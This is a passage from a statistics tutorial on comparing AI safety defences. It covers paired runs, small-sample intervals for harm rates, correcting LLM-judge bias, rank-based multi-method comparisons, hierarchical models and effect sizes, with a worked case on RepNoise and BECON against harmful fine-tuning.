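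These pairs were useful because a shuffle that puts the malicious tool where it is more likely to be chosen does so with or without the defence. Giving two training runs the same seed doesn't always link them in this way. The seed determines a sequence of random numbers, which the program uses in order. If one method uses one extra number early on, every later random choice can differ, and the two runs may have no more in common than runs with different seeds.

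The benefit depends on the correlation r between the paired scores. If both methods vary by the same amount, the variance of the difference within a pair is:

variance of the difference = 2 × (1 − r) × variance of one run

Pairing halves the variance at r = 0.5 but doesn't reduce it at r = 0, where the team loses power by analysing the runs as pairs. With five runs per method, the average gap must be 2.78 standard errors for a paired t-test to be significant, compared with 2.31 for an unpaired one, and the sign-flip test can't be significant however large the gap is.

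Five pairs are too few to estimate r reliably, so it is better to decide whether runs are paired by looking at what they share. Two runs can reasonably be treated as a pair if they start from the same weights, see the same training data in the same order and face the same attacks. Researchers may need one seed for the data order and another for everything else, so that a change in one part of the program doesn't affect the rest. If the runs share only a seed number, researchers should treat them as two separate groups.

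### Confidence intervals for small samples

The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. For a harm rate p measured on n prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

This formula is unreliable when harmful answers are rare. If a model gives none, p and the standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% and leaves no room for uncertainty. The bootstrap has the same problem, because resampling 20 harmless answers can only produce harmless answers. If the true harm rate is 1%, a test with 100 prompts will find no harmful answers 37% of the time, so these "95%" intervals will miss the true value at least that often.

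Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several intervals on 80,000 simulated datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. It did so less often with fewer questions, and the bootstrap interval also fell well short of 95%. These figures are averages over all success rates, so they understate the problem for safety tests, where harm rates are often close to zero.

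Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The *Wilson interval* moves the estimate towards 50% and never goes below 0% or above 100%. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

The *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, which is how plausible each rate was considered before the test. Bowyer and colleagues treat all rates as equally plausible. After h harmful answers in n prompts, the plausibility of each rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + h and 1 + n − h, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution.

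| Harmful answers | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0.1% to 16.1% |
| 1 of 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 1.2% to 23.8% |
| 7 of 100 | 2.0% to 12.0% | 3.4% to 13.7% | 3.5% to 13.8% |

To compare two models tested on separate prompts, a computer can draw a few thousand plausible rates of harmful answers for each model, subtract them in pairs and take the middle 95% of the differences. It can also count how often one model's rate is lower. If model A gives 12 harmful answers out of 100 and model B gives 7, model B is safer in about 88% of the draws. People often misread a p-value as this kind of probability. The 88% depends on the prior, so someone who thinks that most new defences do almost nothing should be less confident than that.

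Bowyer and colleagues found that a wrong prior generally did not make their Bayesian intervals less reliable than the usual ones. Bayesian models also extend easily to clustered prompts, where their model was the only method tested that stayed accurate on small samples. The UK AI Security Institute has developed a framework called HiBayES for such layered data.

For two models tested on the same prompts, the evidence has since moved away from their Bayesian method. Arawjo found in simulations that it deteriorates beyond about 125 items and that an older formula, the *Bonett-Price interval*, is more reliable in the worst cases and much faster. This formula adds one imaginary prompt to each side of the disagreement before calculating the usual interval. In the invented team's luckiest case, where the models disagreed on five prompts and all five went against A, the intervals for B's advantage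 are:

- usual formula: 0.7 to 9.3 points
- bootstrap: 1 to 10 points
- Bonett-Price: −0.1 to 9.9 points

The first two exclude zero, although McNemar's exact test gives a p-value above 0.05. The Bonett-Price interval just includes zero. (It disagrees here with the mid-p test, which Arawjo also recommends, so a result this close to the line is best described as borderline.)

Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. When yes-or-no results were compared on the same items, no bootstrap version reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. One simulation repeatedly drew 20 tickets from a real set of 120 support tickets on which eight prompts had been tried. The simplest bootstrap intervals for the difference between two prompts contained the true value in 88% of draws, and a version intended as an improvement did so in 82%.

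The bootstrap is even less suitable for a few training runs, because it underestimates the spread and doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate. With five runs, a bootstrap interval is only about two thirds as wide as a t-test interval (the mean plus or minus 2.78 standard errors). With three runs, it is less than half as wide.

### Scores from a language-model judge

All these methods take the scores as given, even when a language-model judge assigned them. Researchers usually check the judge against human ratings on a small sample, report that agreement is high, and then run statistical tests on the judge's scores as if they were human ratings.

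Arawjo's simulations show that high agreement between a judge and humans does not rule out frequent false positives. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". The rate returned to 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a strongly biased judge with an agreement of 0.81 could still have a false positive rate of about 37%.

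A judge can agree with people on almost every answer and still score one method slightly too high, for example because its answers are longer. With enough prompts, even a small bias becomes statistically significant. A more consistent judge can make this worse, presumably because there is less random noise to hide the bias. The exact rates depend on the biases Arawjo simulated.

In a real example, six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed reasonably well with human ratings (0.66). By these scores, essays on one topic were significantly worse than essays on another (p = 0.0003), but the human ratings of all 860 essays showed no significant difference between the topics.

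The remedy Arawjo proposes is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Applied to two defences, it works roughly like this:

1. The judge scores both models' answers to every prompt.
2. People score both models' answers to a random sample of the prompts.
3. The team calculates how far the judge's estimate of the gap differs from the human one on that sample.
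4. It corrects the gap on the full set by that amount, and widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in the correction.

If the judge's scores put B ahead by 5 points on 1,000 prompts but overstate B's lead by 3 points on the sample, the corrected lead is 2 points. Refined versions of the method rely less on the judge when its scores correlate weakly with the human scores. Arawjo built corrected versions of nine common tests, including the Wilcoxon signed-rank and Mann-Whitney tests. In simulations with several kinds of bias, their false positive rates stayed close to 5%. In the essay example, the corrected analysis found no significant difference.

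The judge's scores are still useful after the correction, because they make the human ratings go further. If people rate N_lab of the N items, and ρ is the correlation between human and judge scores, the ratings are worth approximately:

N_lab ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − N_lab ÷ N)]

With 30 human ratings, 1,000 judged items and a ρ² of 0.4, the estimate is as precise as one from about 49 human ratings. At a ρ² of 0.2, the figure falls to 37, and Arawjo considers a judge below that level not worth using. The human sample must be random, and the team must not use it to improve the judge's instructions. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-rated items per method and gives no corrected results for fewer than 15. A safety team may need many more, because 30 answers will often include no harmful ones, and the team then can't estimate how often the judge misses harm.

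## Comparing several methods across several tasks

Papers that propose a method usually compare it with several others on several tasks. They print the scores in a table, with a column for each method and a row for each task, and put the best score in each row in bold. Suppose the invented team now tests its two defences and three others against five kinds of attack and gets these harm rates:

| Task | A | B | C | D | E |
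|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 3% | **2%** | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Role-play | 8% | **7%** | 9% | 11% | 10% |
| Translated requests | 6% | **5%** | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| Long conversations | 12% | **11%** | 14% | 13% | 15% |
| GCG suffixes | **40%** | 70% | 45% | 50% | 60% |
| Average | **13.8%** | 19.0% | 15.8% | 17.4% | 20.0% |

A reader who counts bold scores will choose B, which has four of the five, but A ranks first on the averages and B ranks fourth. The averages mostly reflect the GCG row, where the harm rates differ by up to 30 points, compared with 4 in every other row. GCG gets this much weight only because of the scale of the scores, although a team might have good reasons to weight it that heavily.

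Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, argues that averages across tasks mean little unless the scores are comparable, as they might be for records of one disease from several hospitals. The problem is worse when one task is scored as a percentage and another by a judge's rating from 1 to 5. Researchers often rescale the scores first, but this doesn't always help. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied programs that learn to play Atari games, where scores are usually rescaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. Two of the programs scored above 50 on James Bond. Across 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds about 0.9 to the average, almost as much as playing every game at human level.

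Counting bold scores ignores how large each win is. Some researchers count only the statistically significant wins, which Demšar thinks is worse. If one method beat another on all of 1,000 independent tasks, it would clearly be better, even if no single win was significant.

### Ranks and the critical difference

Demšar recommends a procedure that uses ranks, so that every task has the same weight:

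1. Rank the methods within each task, giving 1 to the best. Tied methods share the average of their ranks.
2. Average each method's ranks over the tasks.
3. Use the *Friedman test* to check whether these mean ranks differ more than they would if every order of the methods were equally likely on every task.
4. If they do, use the *Nemenyi test* to find out which pairs of methods differ.

In the example, A and B both have a mean rank of 1.8, C has 3.0, D has 3.8 and E has 4.6. For k methods and N tasks, with mean ranks R, the Friedman statistic is:

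χ² = 12N ÷ (k(k + 1)) × [sum of R² − k(k + 1)² ÷ 4]

This gives 2 × (51.08 − 45) = 12.16. The usual p-value for this statistic is reliable only with more than about ten tasks and five methods, and it tends to be too high. Demšar therefore prefers a correction by Iman and Davenport:

F = (N − 1)χ² ÷ (N(k − 1) − χ²)

Here F is 6.20 and the p-value is about 0.003, so at least some of the defences seem to differ. In the Nemenyi test, two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least one *critical difference* apart:

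critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) ÷ 6N)

The value of q comes from a table and already accounts for comparing every pair of methods. For five methods at the 5% level, it is 2.728.

| Tasks | Critical difference for five methods |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 2.73 |
| 10 | 1.93 |
| 20 | 1.36 |
| 113 | 0.57 |

Mean ranks run from 1 to 5, so they can differ by at most 4. With five tasks, showing a difference between two methods requires one to rank near the top on almost every task and the other near the bottom. The team can conclude that A and B are better than E, since both gaps are 2.8, but it can't conclude that any other pair differs. With 113 tasks, as in one large suite of datasets for testing probes, a gap of 0.57 is enough.

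The formula counts each task as one observation, however many prompts it contains. Dividing the team's five tasks into 20 categories of harm would therefore halve the critical difference without adding any prompts. The smaller value would not be valid, because the procedure assumes independent tasks, and categories that share an attack and a judge are not independent.

A better way to gain power is to make fewer comparisons. Demšar compared four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets. The Friedman test was significant, but Demšar found no significant difference between any pair with the Nemenyi test, because the average ranks of the best and worst versions differed by 1.18 and the critical difference was 1.25. When Demšar compared the three modified versions only with the original, two of them were significantly better. A team that wants to know whether its new method beats the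 existing ones should therefore not test the existing ones against each other.

### How the other methods affect the result

A and B have the same mean rank in the example only because C, D and E are in the table. These three all fall between A and B on the GCG task, so B is four places behind A there, while A is only one place behind B on each of the other four tasks. Without C, D and E, B would have a mean rank of 1.2 and A would have 1.8, even though neither defence's scores would have changed.

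Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show that these tests can give a significant difference between two methods that perform equally well. In their example, methods A and B each win on ten of 20 datasets by the same margin, so any ordinary test of the pair gives p = 1. Three more methods are then added, which rank between A and B on the datasets where A wins but not on those where B wins. The mean ranks of A and B now differ by 1.5, more than the critical difference of 1.4.

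This could easily happen in a paper that lists a new method and several weaker versions of it. On tasks where the new method beats the baseline, the weaker versions often do too, which pushes the baseline further down the ranking. On tasks where the baseline wins, the new method ranks just behind it, so the extra versions widen the gap in rank only when the new method wins.

Including other methods in a comparison can also hide a real difference between two methods. Benavoli and colleagues simulated two methods on 20 datasets, and the sign test detected the difference between them 94% of the time. When they added three much better methods, the test based on mean ranks detected it only 4.6% of the time. The added methods never ranked between the original two, but they raised the critical difference so much that the test could detect a difference only if one of the two beat the other on all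 20 datasets.

In a test on real data, two classifiers were compared on 54 datasets alongside two others chosen from a set of five. The difference between the first two was significant with seven of the ten possible choices of the other two.

Their remedy is to compare each pair separately with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, or with the sign test if the differences are not symmetric, and then correct for the number of comparisons. For the two classifiers, the signed-rank test gave p = 0.0002 regardless of which other methods were in the table. This seems clearly right for a paper about a new method, because readers want to know whether the method beats the baseline, not how many weaker variants the team also tried.

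### Correcting for several comparisons

Comparing every pair of five methods takes ten tests. If no methods differed and the tests were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level about 40% of the time. The simplest fix is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. *Holm's procedure* gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It tests the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold after each significant result.

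Suppose the team has extended its experiment to 12 tasks and compares B with each of the other four defences:

| B compared with | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.004 | 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| D | 0.015 | 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.0167 | Yes |
| C | 0.030 | 0.05 ÷ 2 = 0.025 | No |
| A | 0.040 | 0.05 | No |

Holm's procedure stops at the first failure, so the comparison with A isn't significant even though its p-value of 0.040 is below 0.05. With Bonferroni, only the comparison with E would have been significant. Hochberg's related procedure starts from the largest p-value, and with it all four comparisons would have been significant. Demšar notes that Hochberg's procedure may produce too many false positives in some circumstances, and that such procedures rarely differ much in practice. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data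 Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) extends Demšar's recommendations for teams that need to compare every pair of methods.

The correction has to cover every comparison that the team would have reported if it had come out well. If the team also tried three other ways of scoring harm, dividing the significance threshold by four is not enough.

Benavoli and colleagues' remedy requires more tasks than many safety papers have. Five tasks are too few for the signed-rank test to reach significance, even without a correction. Meeting Holm's strictest threshold takes at least eight tasks for four comparisons and nine tasks for ten comparisons. The Nemenyi test did find differences with five tasks, but it used the ranks of all five methods, which is what Benavoli and colleagues object to. Its formula is also an approximation meant for more than ten tasks.

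### Interquartile means

Agarwal and colleagues prefer not to use significance tests. They recommend one summary score for each method, with an interval around it. The score is the *interquartile mean*, the average of the rescaled scores from all runs on all tasks after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. One extreme task has little influence on it, but unlike a median, it still changes if a method fails on nearly half of the tasks.

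The interval comes from a *stratified bootstrap*, which resamples the runs separately within each task. The interval covers the middle 95% of the interquartile means computed from these resamples.

To test these tools, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and drew smaller samples from the results. Most papers on this benchmark had reported medians from three to five runs, and the published medians may have put two of the algorithms in the wrong order. Establishing a 25% improvement with medians took about 25 runs, and establishing a 10% improvement took 100. Interquartile means needed far fewer runs, and their confidence intervals were accurate with about ten runs but too narrow with three. Adding tasks would not entirely fix this, because resampling so few runs understates the spread in every task.

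The interquartile mean drops the worst quarter of the scores, which is a serious drawback for safety work. In the invented table, B looks better because its interquartile mean is 7.7% and A's is 8.7%. But this leaves out B's 70% on GCG suffixes, the attack that an attacker would choose. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the average of the worst quarter, for readers who care most about the hardest tasks. A safety paper should probably give that figure more prominence than the interquartile mean.

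The standard version of the interval also treats the tasks as fixed. It estimates how the result might change if the team trained its models again and tested them on the same games. Agarwal and colleagues also tried resampling the games to estimate performance on a different set, which made the intervals much wider. Researchers can easily overlook this choice. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which adapts the method to AI agents that operate a computer, resamples test scenarios and repeated attempts within each app but not the apps themselves, so its intervals don't cover apps outside the test.

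### Hierarchical models

A *hierarchical model* analyses all the tasks together, as a sample from a larger group of tasks. It assumes that a method has an average result across that group, that its true results on particular tasks vary around that average, and that each observed score is the true result plus noise. The model estimates the average, the amount of variation and each task's true result at the same time.

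As a result, the estimate for each task moves towards the average, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. In the simplest case:

estimate for a task = average + w × (observed − average), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true results across tasks, and s is the standard error of the score on this task. Suppose B leads A by 12 points on one task, with a standard error of 4, and by 4 points on average across tasks. If τ is 3 points, w is 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36, so the estimated lead on that task is 6.9 points. If τ is 10 points, the estimated lead is 10.9 points. A surprising result on a small task therefore gets less weight when the other tasks agree closely.

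*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software for such models from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems for the British government. One example uses GAIA, a set of 165 problems for testing AI agents. Each AI model tried each problem up to ten times at a given setting, and on most problems it either always succeeded or always failed. A statistical model that gave each problem its own success rate fitted these results much better than one that didn't. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, applied a similar approach to tests of resistance to attacks, grouping prompts with similar meanings, and their estimates had errors 4% to 73% smaller.

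The hierarchical analysis may change the results little when there is plenty of data. Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, three of which had at least 1,000 questions, and found the same two differences with ordinary t-tests as with the hierarchical model.

The approach should be most useful when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares its models, which are part of the HiBayES software, with a bootstrap of whole clusters. It reports that when the amount of data varied, the models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helped an agent changed only a quarter as much as the bootstrap's. This stability is encouraging, but it can also occur because the model's assumptions outweigh the data.

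Luettgau and colleagues say that the method needs no correction for multiple comparisons because one model estimates everything together. This claim has some merit, since shrinkage makes extreme results less common. But shrinkage doesn't guarantee a false positive rate of 5%, and it can't protect against a team that runs several analyses and publishes the most favourable one.

They treat two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is harder to defend. Suppose a model gives 2 harmful answers to 20 prompts with one defence, and 1,000 harmful answers to 10,000 prompts with another. The intervals would be roughly 3% to 30% and 9% to 11%, so the defences would count as equivalent, even though the true rate of harmful answers could be three times as high with the first. A better approach is to calculate the probability that the difference is too small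 to matter in practice, as Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) do in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*.

### Comparisons with three to five tasks

With so few tasks, a hierarchical model depends heavily on its prior. The true scatter between three tasks could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured scatter, so the data can't determine how much to shrink each result.

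An example in the HiBayES paper has only two groups of tasks, coding and reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions correctly. The prior for the scatter between groups had a scale equivalent to about 2.5 percentage points near 50% accuracy, but the groups differed by 37 points. The software still produced an interval for overall performance, whereas a t-interval based on two groups would have covered every possible score.

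Resampling the tasks doesn't solve the problem either. With three tasks, one resample in 27 consists of the lowest-scoring task three times. That is more than 2.5% of resamples, so the 95% interval for the average runs from the lowest task score to the highest. If each task is equally likely to score above or below the true average, all three will fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true average only about 75% of the time. Arawjo's software, evalstats, avoids such cases by reporting no statistics for fewer than 15 observations.

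A team with three to five tasks can still make a well-supported claim about those tasks. It could compare B with its main rival on each task, using separate training runs as the observations, and apply Holm's procedure across the tasks. For five tasks, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.01. If every run of B beats every run of the rival, a permutation test can reach that with five runs per method but not with four.

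## Choosing and reporting an effect size

A statistical test can show that one defence probably beats another on a task, but anyone deciding whether to use the defence also needs to know by how much. The same data can look impressive or trivial depending on which measure of effect size a team reports.

### Comparing two harm rates

In the invented team's first experiment, 12% of answers were harmful with defence A and 7% with defence B. Medical statisticians call these probabilities *risks*. The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the odds of a harmful answer are 12 ÷ 88 = 0.136 for A and 7 ÷ 93 = 0.075 for B.

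| Measure | Calculation | Counting harmful answers | Counting safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | B's rate − A's rate | −5 points | +5 points |
| Risk ratio | B's rate ÷ A's rate | 0.58 | 1.06 |
| Odds ratio | B's odds ÷ A's odds | 0.55 | 1.81 |

The risk difference is the most useful effect size for deciding whether to deploy a defence, because it converts directly into numbers of answers. Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. Switching from A to B would prevent about 50 harmful answers. If B also refused an extra 0.1% of harmless requests, that would be about 10,000 more refusals, or 200 for each harmful answer prevented. A developer can use these numbers to judge whether the switch is worthwhile, but can't calculate them from "42% fewer harmful answers" alone.

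The risk ratio is better than the risk difference for estimating how a defence will do where the baseline rate is different. If another model gives harmful answers 3% of the time with A, subtracting 5 points would give an impossible −2%, while multiplying by 0.58 gives about 1.8%. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) warn about this problem with differences in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, part of a handbook for medical reviewers. Many researchers think that ratios also vary less between settings, but Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, note that others have challenged the arguments for this view. A safety team could check which of the two varies less across its own tasks.

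A risk ratio also depends on which outcome the team counts. The 42% reduction in harmful answers is the same result as a 6% increase in safe ones. Higgins and colleagues suggest counting the rarer outcome, which in most safety tests is harmful answers.

The odds ratio is mainly useful inside statistical models, including many hierarchical ones, because a model that works with odds can't predict a rate below 0% or above 100%. It is a poor choice for a headline result because readers tend to mistake it for a risk ratio, which exaggerates the effect, especially when the outcome is common. *Measuring dichotomous outcomes using risk ratios, odds ratios, and the risk difference* (Richardson, Dwan and Kanellopoulou, 2023) gives an example in which 75% of one group and 50% of another have the outcome. The risk ratio is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 3. With rates of 7.5% and 5%, the two ratios would be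 nearly the same.

Both ratios are undefined when the baseline gives no harmful answers, because the calculation divides by zero. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts. If the baseline gives 0 harmful answers out of 100 and the new method gives 1, this produces a risk ratio of 3, which looks alarming even though it reflects a single harmful answer. With counts this small, it is better to report the counts.

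Any effect size needs a confidence interval. For 7 harmful answers against 12, the 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.24 to 1.42, so the data are compatible with anything from a 76% reduction to a 42% increase.

### Comparing scores over several runs

In the earlier example with five training runs per defence, harm rates averaged 12.6% with A and 7.2% with B, a difference of 5.4 percentage points.

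*Cohen's d* divides that difference by the typical spread between runs:

d = (mean of A − mean of B) ÷ s, where s = √{[(n_A − 1)s²_A + (n_B − 1)s²_B] ÷ (n_A + n_B − 2)}

Here s is 2.12 points, so d is 2.55. With few runs, d is too large on average, even if nobody has selected the result for being significant. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends a corrected version called *Hedges' g*:

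g = d × [1 − 3 ÷ (4(n_A + n_B) − 9)]

The correction multiplies d by 0.90 with five runs per method and by 0.80 with three. In this example, g is 2.30.

The *probability of superiority* is the share of the Mann-Whitney test's pairings that one method wins, with ties counting half. B won 24 of 25 pairings, so its probability of superiority is 0.96. *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics* (Vargha and Delaney, 2000) develops this measure, often called Vargha and Delaney's A, from an earlier one designed for normally distributed scores. *Cliff's delta* is the share of pairings won minus the share lost, which is 0.92 here.

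The *Hodges-Lehmann shift* uses the same 25 pairings but keeps the size of each difference. It is the median of those differences, which is 6 points here. A single outlying run has little influence on it. Unlike the other measures, it is in percentage points, which a developer can relate to actual harm.

Delta does not measure the size of the gap between two sets of scores that don't overlap. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) compared two language models on 164 programming problems. All 30 runs of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored higher than all 67 runs of Qwen2.5-Coder, so delta was 1.0. The average gap was 11 points, but delta would also have been 1.0 if Gemini's worst run had solved one more problem than Qwen's best.

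### Why "large" doesn't mean important

Cohen's d depends heavily on how much data goes into each score. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, used data from about 1,000 people who judged whether strings of letters were words. People were about 16 milliseconds faster when a similar string had flashed up just before the word. For single responses, d was 0.087. Averaging each person's times over 20 words raised it to 0.19, and averaging over 420 words raised it to 0.87. The difference in milliseconds stayed the same, but averaging removed noise from each person's score, which reduced the standard deviation that the difference is divided by.

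The same thing happens with prompts. Suppose the true harm rates are 12% and 7%, rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, and every run gets fresh prompts:

| What counts as one score | Standard deviation | Cohen's d | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 29 points | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| One run on 100 prompts | 3.5 points | 1.4 | 0.68 |
| One run on 1,000 prompts | 2.2 points | 2.3 | 0.89 |

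For single yes-or-no answers, delta is the risk difference. A paper that reports d or delta has to state what it averaged before calculating them. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) states that it averages the repeated judge scores for each scenario and then calculates delta over scenarios. Scenarios are a sensible unit, but another team that collected more judge scores per scenario would probably get a larger delta from the same models.

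Researchers conventionally use Cohen's labels for d, which call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. By that standard, the effect of the defence in the table is either below small or far above large, depending on the row. For delta, Ortin sets the cut-offs for these labels at 0.147, 0.33 and 0.474, while Peres (2025), in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, lists 0.11, 0.28 and 0.43. Both sets are converted from Cohen's cut-offs for d, by different methods, so neither adds an independent judgement about how large an effect must be to matter.

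Lakens calls Cohen's labels arbitrary and points out that a treatment which reliably reduced suicides would be valuable even with a d of 0.1. Similarly, halving a harm rate from 0.2% to 0.1% gives a d of only 0.03 on single answers, but any developer would want that reduction if the harmful answers were instructions for a weapon. By contrast, a defence that lowers the rate of mildly rude answers by half a percentage point could have a "large" d simply because its results vary little between runs.

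### RepNoise and BECON over three seeds

A recent comparison shows how much these choices matter with real data. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) introduced BECON, a defence that shapes a model so that each step of harmful fine-tuning has little effect. They compared it with baselines including RepNoise, an older defence that tries to make a model's internal representation of harmful material look like random noise. They applied both defences to Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned the defended models on harmful examples, and measured what share of the models' answers to 699 malicious questions a classifier flagged as harmful.

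The main tables for these attacks use one seed, to save computing. RepNoise did much better than BECON in two settings, one with 20 passes through the harmful data (*epochs*) and one with a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger. Both methods were then run with three seeds in those settings. Lower scores are better, and positive differences favour BECON.

| | 20 epochs | Higher learning rate |
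|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, by seed | 15.74, 44.35, 36.91 | 9.63, 46.21, 42.20 |
| BECON, by seed | 27.47, 24.61, 24.57 | 34.33, 33.05, 32.90 |
| Difference in means | 6.8 points | −0.7 points |
| Hedges' g | 0.51 | −0.04 |
| Pairings won by BECON | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Probability of superiority | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cliff's delta | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Hodges-Lehmann shift | 12.3 points | 9.2 points |
| Exact Mann-Whitney p-value | 0.70 | 0.70 |

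RepNoise does better than BECON in both settings with the first seed, but BECON does better with the other two. The main tables report only the first seed.

In the higher-learning-rate setting, RepNoise has a slightly better mean, but BECON wins six of the nine pairings between runs. RepNoise's one good run beats each BECON run by 23 to 25 points, for a total of 71, while its two bad runs lose to each BECON run by 8 to 13 points, for a total of 65. The mean takes the size of these margins into account, whereas the pairings count every win equally. Both summaries are valid, the mean for comparing average harm over many trained models and the pairings for judging which method is more likely to do better in a single try.

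With so few runs, delta can also change only in steps of 0.22. BECON's effect barely counts as "medium" by Ortin's cut-offs. One more pairing in the same direction would have made it "large", and one fewer would have made it "negligible".

Cohen's d assumes that both methods vary by about the same amount, but at 20 epochs RepNoise's scores have a standard deviation of 14.8 points and BECON's have a standard deviation of 1.7. Before the small-sample correction, d is 0.64 with the pooled standard deviation, 0.46 with RepNoise's and 4.1 with BECON's. When the standard deviations differ a lot, Lakens recommends *Glass's delta*, which uses only one group's standard deviation. By convention that group is the baseline, here RepNoise, which gives 0.46. The choice matters less when the standard deviations are similar. For example, *Cross-Domain Robust Pruning for Polyp Segmentation*, a medical imaging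 study, reports values of 1.79, 1.59 and 1.43 for one comparison under three definitions.

BECON's developers ran this test and chose its two settings, which they describe as the ones where RepNoise had done better. But their single-seed tables also show RepNoise ahead at 50 epochs (43.35 against 50.21) and at one other learning rate (52.36 against 54.79). They did not repeat those settings, or any in these tables where BECON did better. Retesting only a competing method's best results is likely to make it look worse, since some of those results will have been lucky. A fair rerun would have covered every setting. The developers did print the score for every seed, which is good practice and the only reason anyone else can do these calculations.

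The two settings may not be independent evidence either. RepNoise's first seed was its best in both, as expected if each seed produced one defended model that was then attacked in two ways.

### Intervals with three runs

An interval shows how little three runs can establish about the size of an effect. For the 20-epoch setting:

| Effect size | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (Welch's t) | 6.8 points | −29 to 43 points |
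| Hodges-Lehmann shift | 12.3 points | −11.7 to 19.8 points (90%) |
| Hedges' g | 0.51 | −1.1 to 2.1 |
| Probability of superiority | 0.67 | 0.10 to 0.97 |

A team can put an interval on the shift by sorting all the pairwise differences, dropping the same number from each end, and taking the range of the rest. *Importin-β modulates the permeability of the nuclear pore complex*, a cell-biology paper, describes this method. With three runs per method, even the full range of the nine differences gives only 90% confidence, so a 95% interval is impossible. With the five runs per defence in the earlier example, dropping two differences from each end gives an interval of 2 to 9 points with about 97% confidence. The method assumes that the two sets of scores have the same shape and differ only in position, which is doubtful for RepNoise and BECON.

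For g, *Fructose-containing sugars and metabolic risk*, a medical review, gives this approximate variance:

variance of g = (n_A + n_B) ÷ (n_A × n_B) + g² ÷ [2(n_A + n_B)]

The 95% interval is g plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. With three runs per method, the first term of the variance alone makes the interval extend at least 1.6 on either side of the estimate. g would have to be above 1.6, twice the "large" cut-off, before the interval could exclude zero. With ten runs per method, it would still have to be above about 0.9.

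The interval for the probability of superiority uses a method from *Transcutaneous Electrical Nerve Stimulation Integrated into Pants*, a trial of pain relief after hip surgery. The method measures how much the share of wins varies from run to run, then calculates the interval on a scale that keeps its limits between 0 and 1. It fails when one side wins every pairing, because the shares then don't vary.

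Many researchers bootstrap delta instead. *rd-spiral* (2025), a software library for simulating chemical patterns, does so with 5,000 resamples. This doesn't work with only three runs per method. About 4% of resamples would contain only RepNoise's good run, giving a delta of −1, and about 30% would contain only its bad runs, giving +1. The 95% interval therefore covers every possible value. If BECON had won all nine pairings, every resample would have given +1, and the interval would have had zero width.

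### The smallest effect worth acting on

To interpret an interval, a team needs to know which differences would change its decision. The *smallest effect worth acting on* is the smallest improvement that would justify switching methods. It depends on how many harmful requests a model gets, how bad the harm is, how much computing the new method adds and how many more harmless requests it refuses. A team should choose it before seeing the results, because afterwards it's easy to find a reason why the observed difference matters. Ortin similarly requires both statistical evidence and practical relevance to call one system better.

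Suppose the invented team decides that differences under 3 points don't matter. It can then use an *equivalence test* to show that two defences are close enough to be interchangeable, which an ordinary non-significant result can't do:

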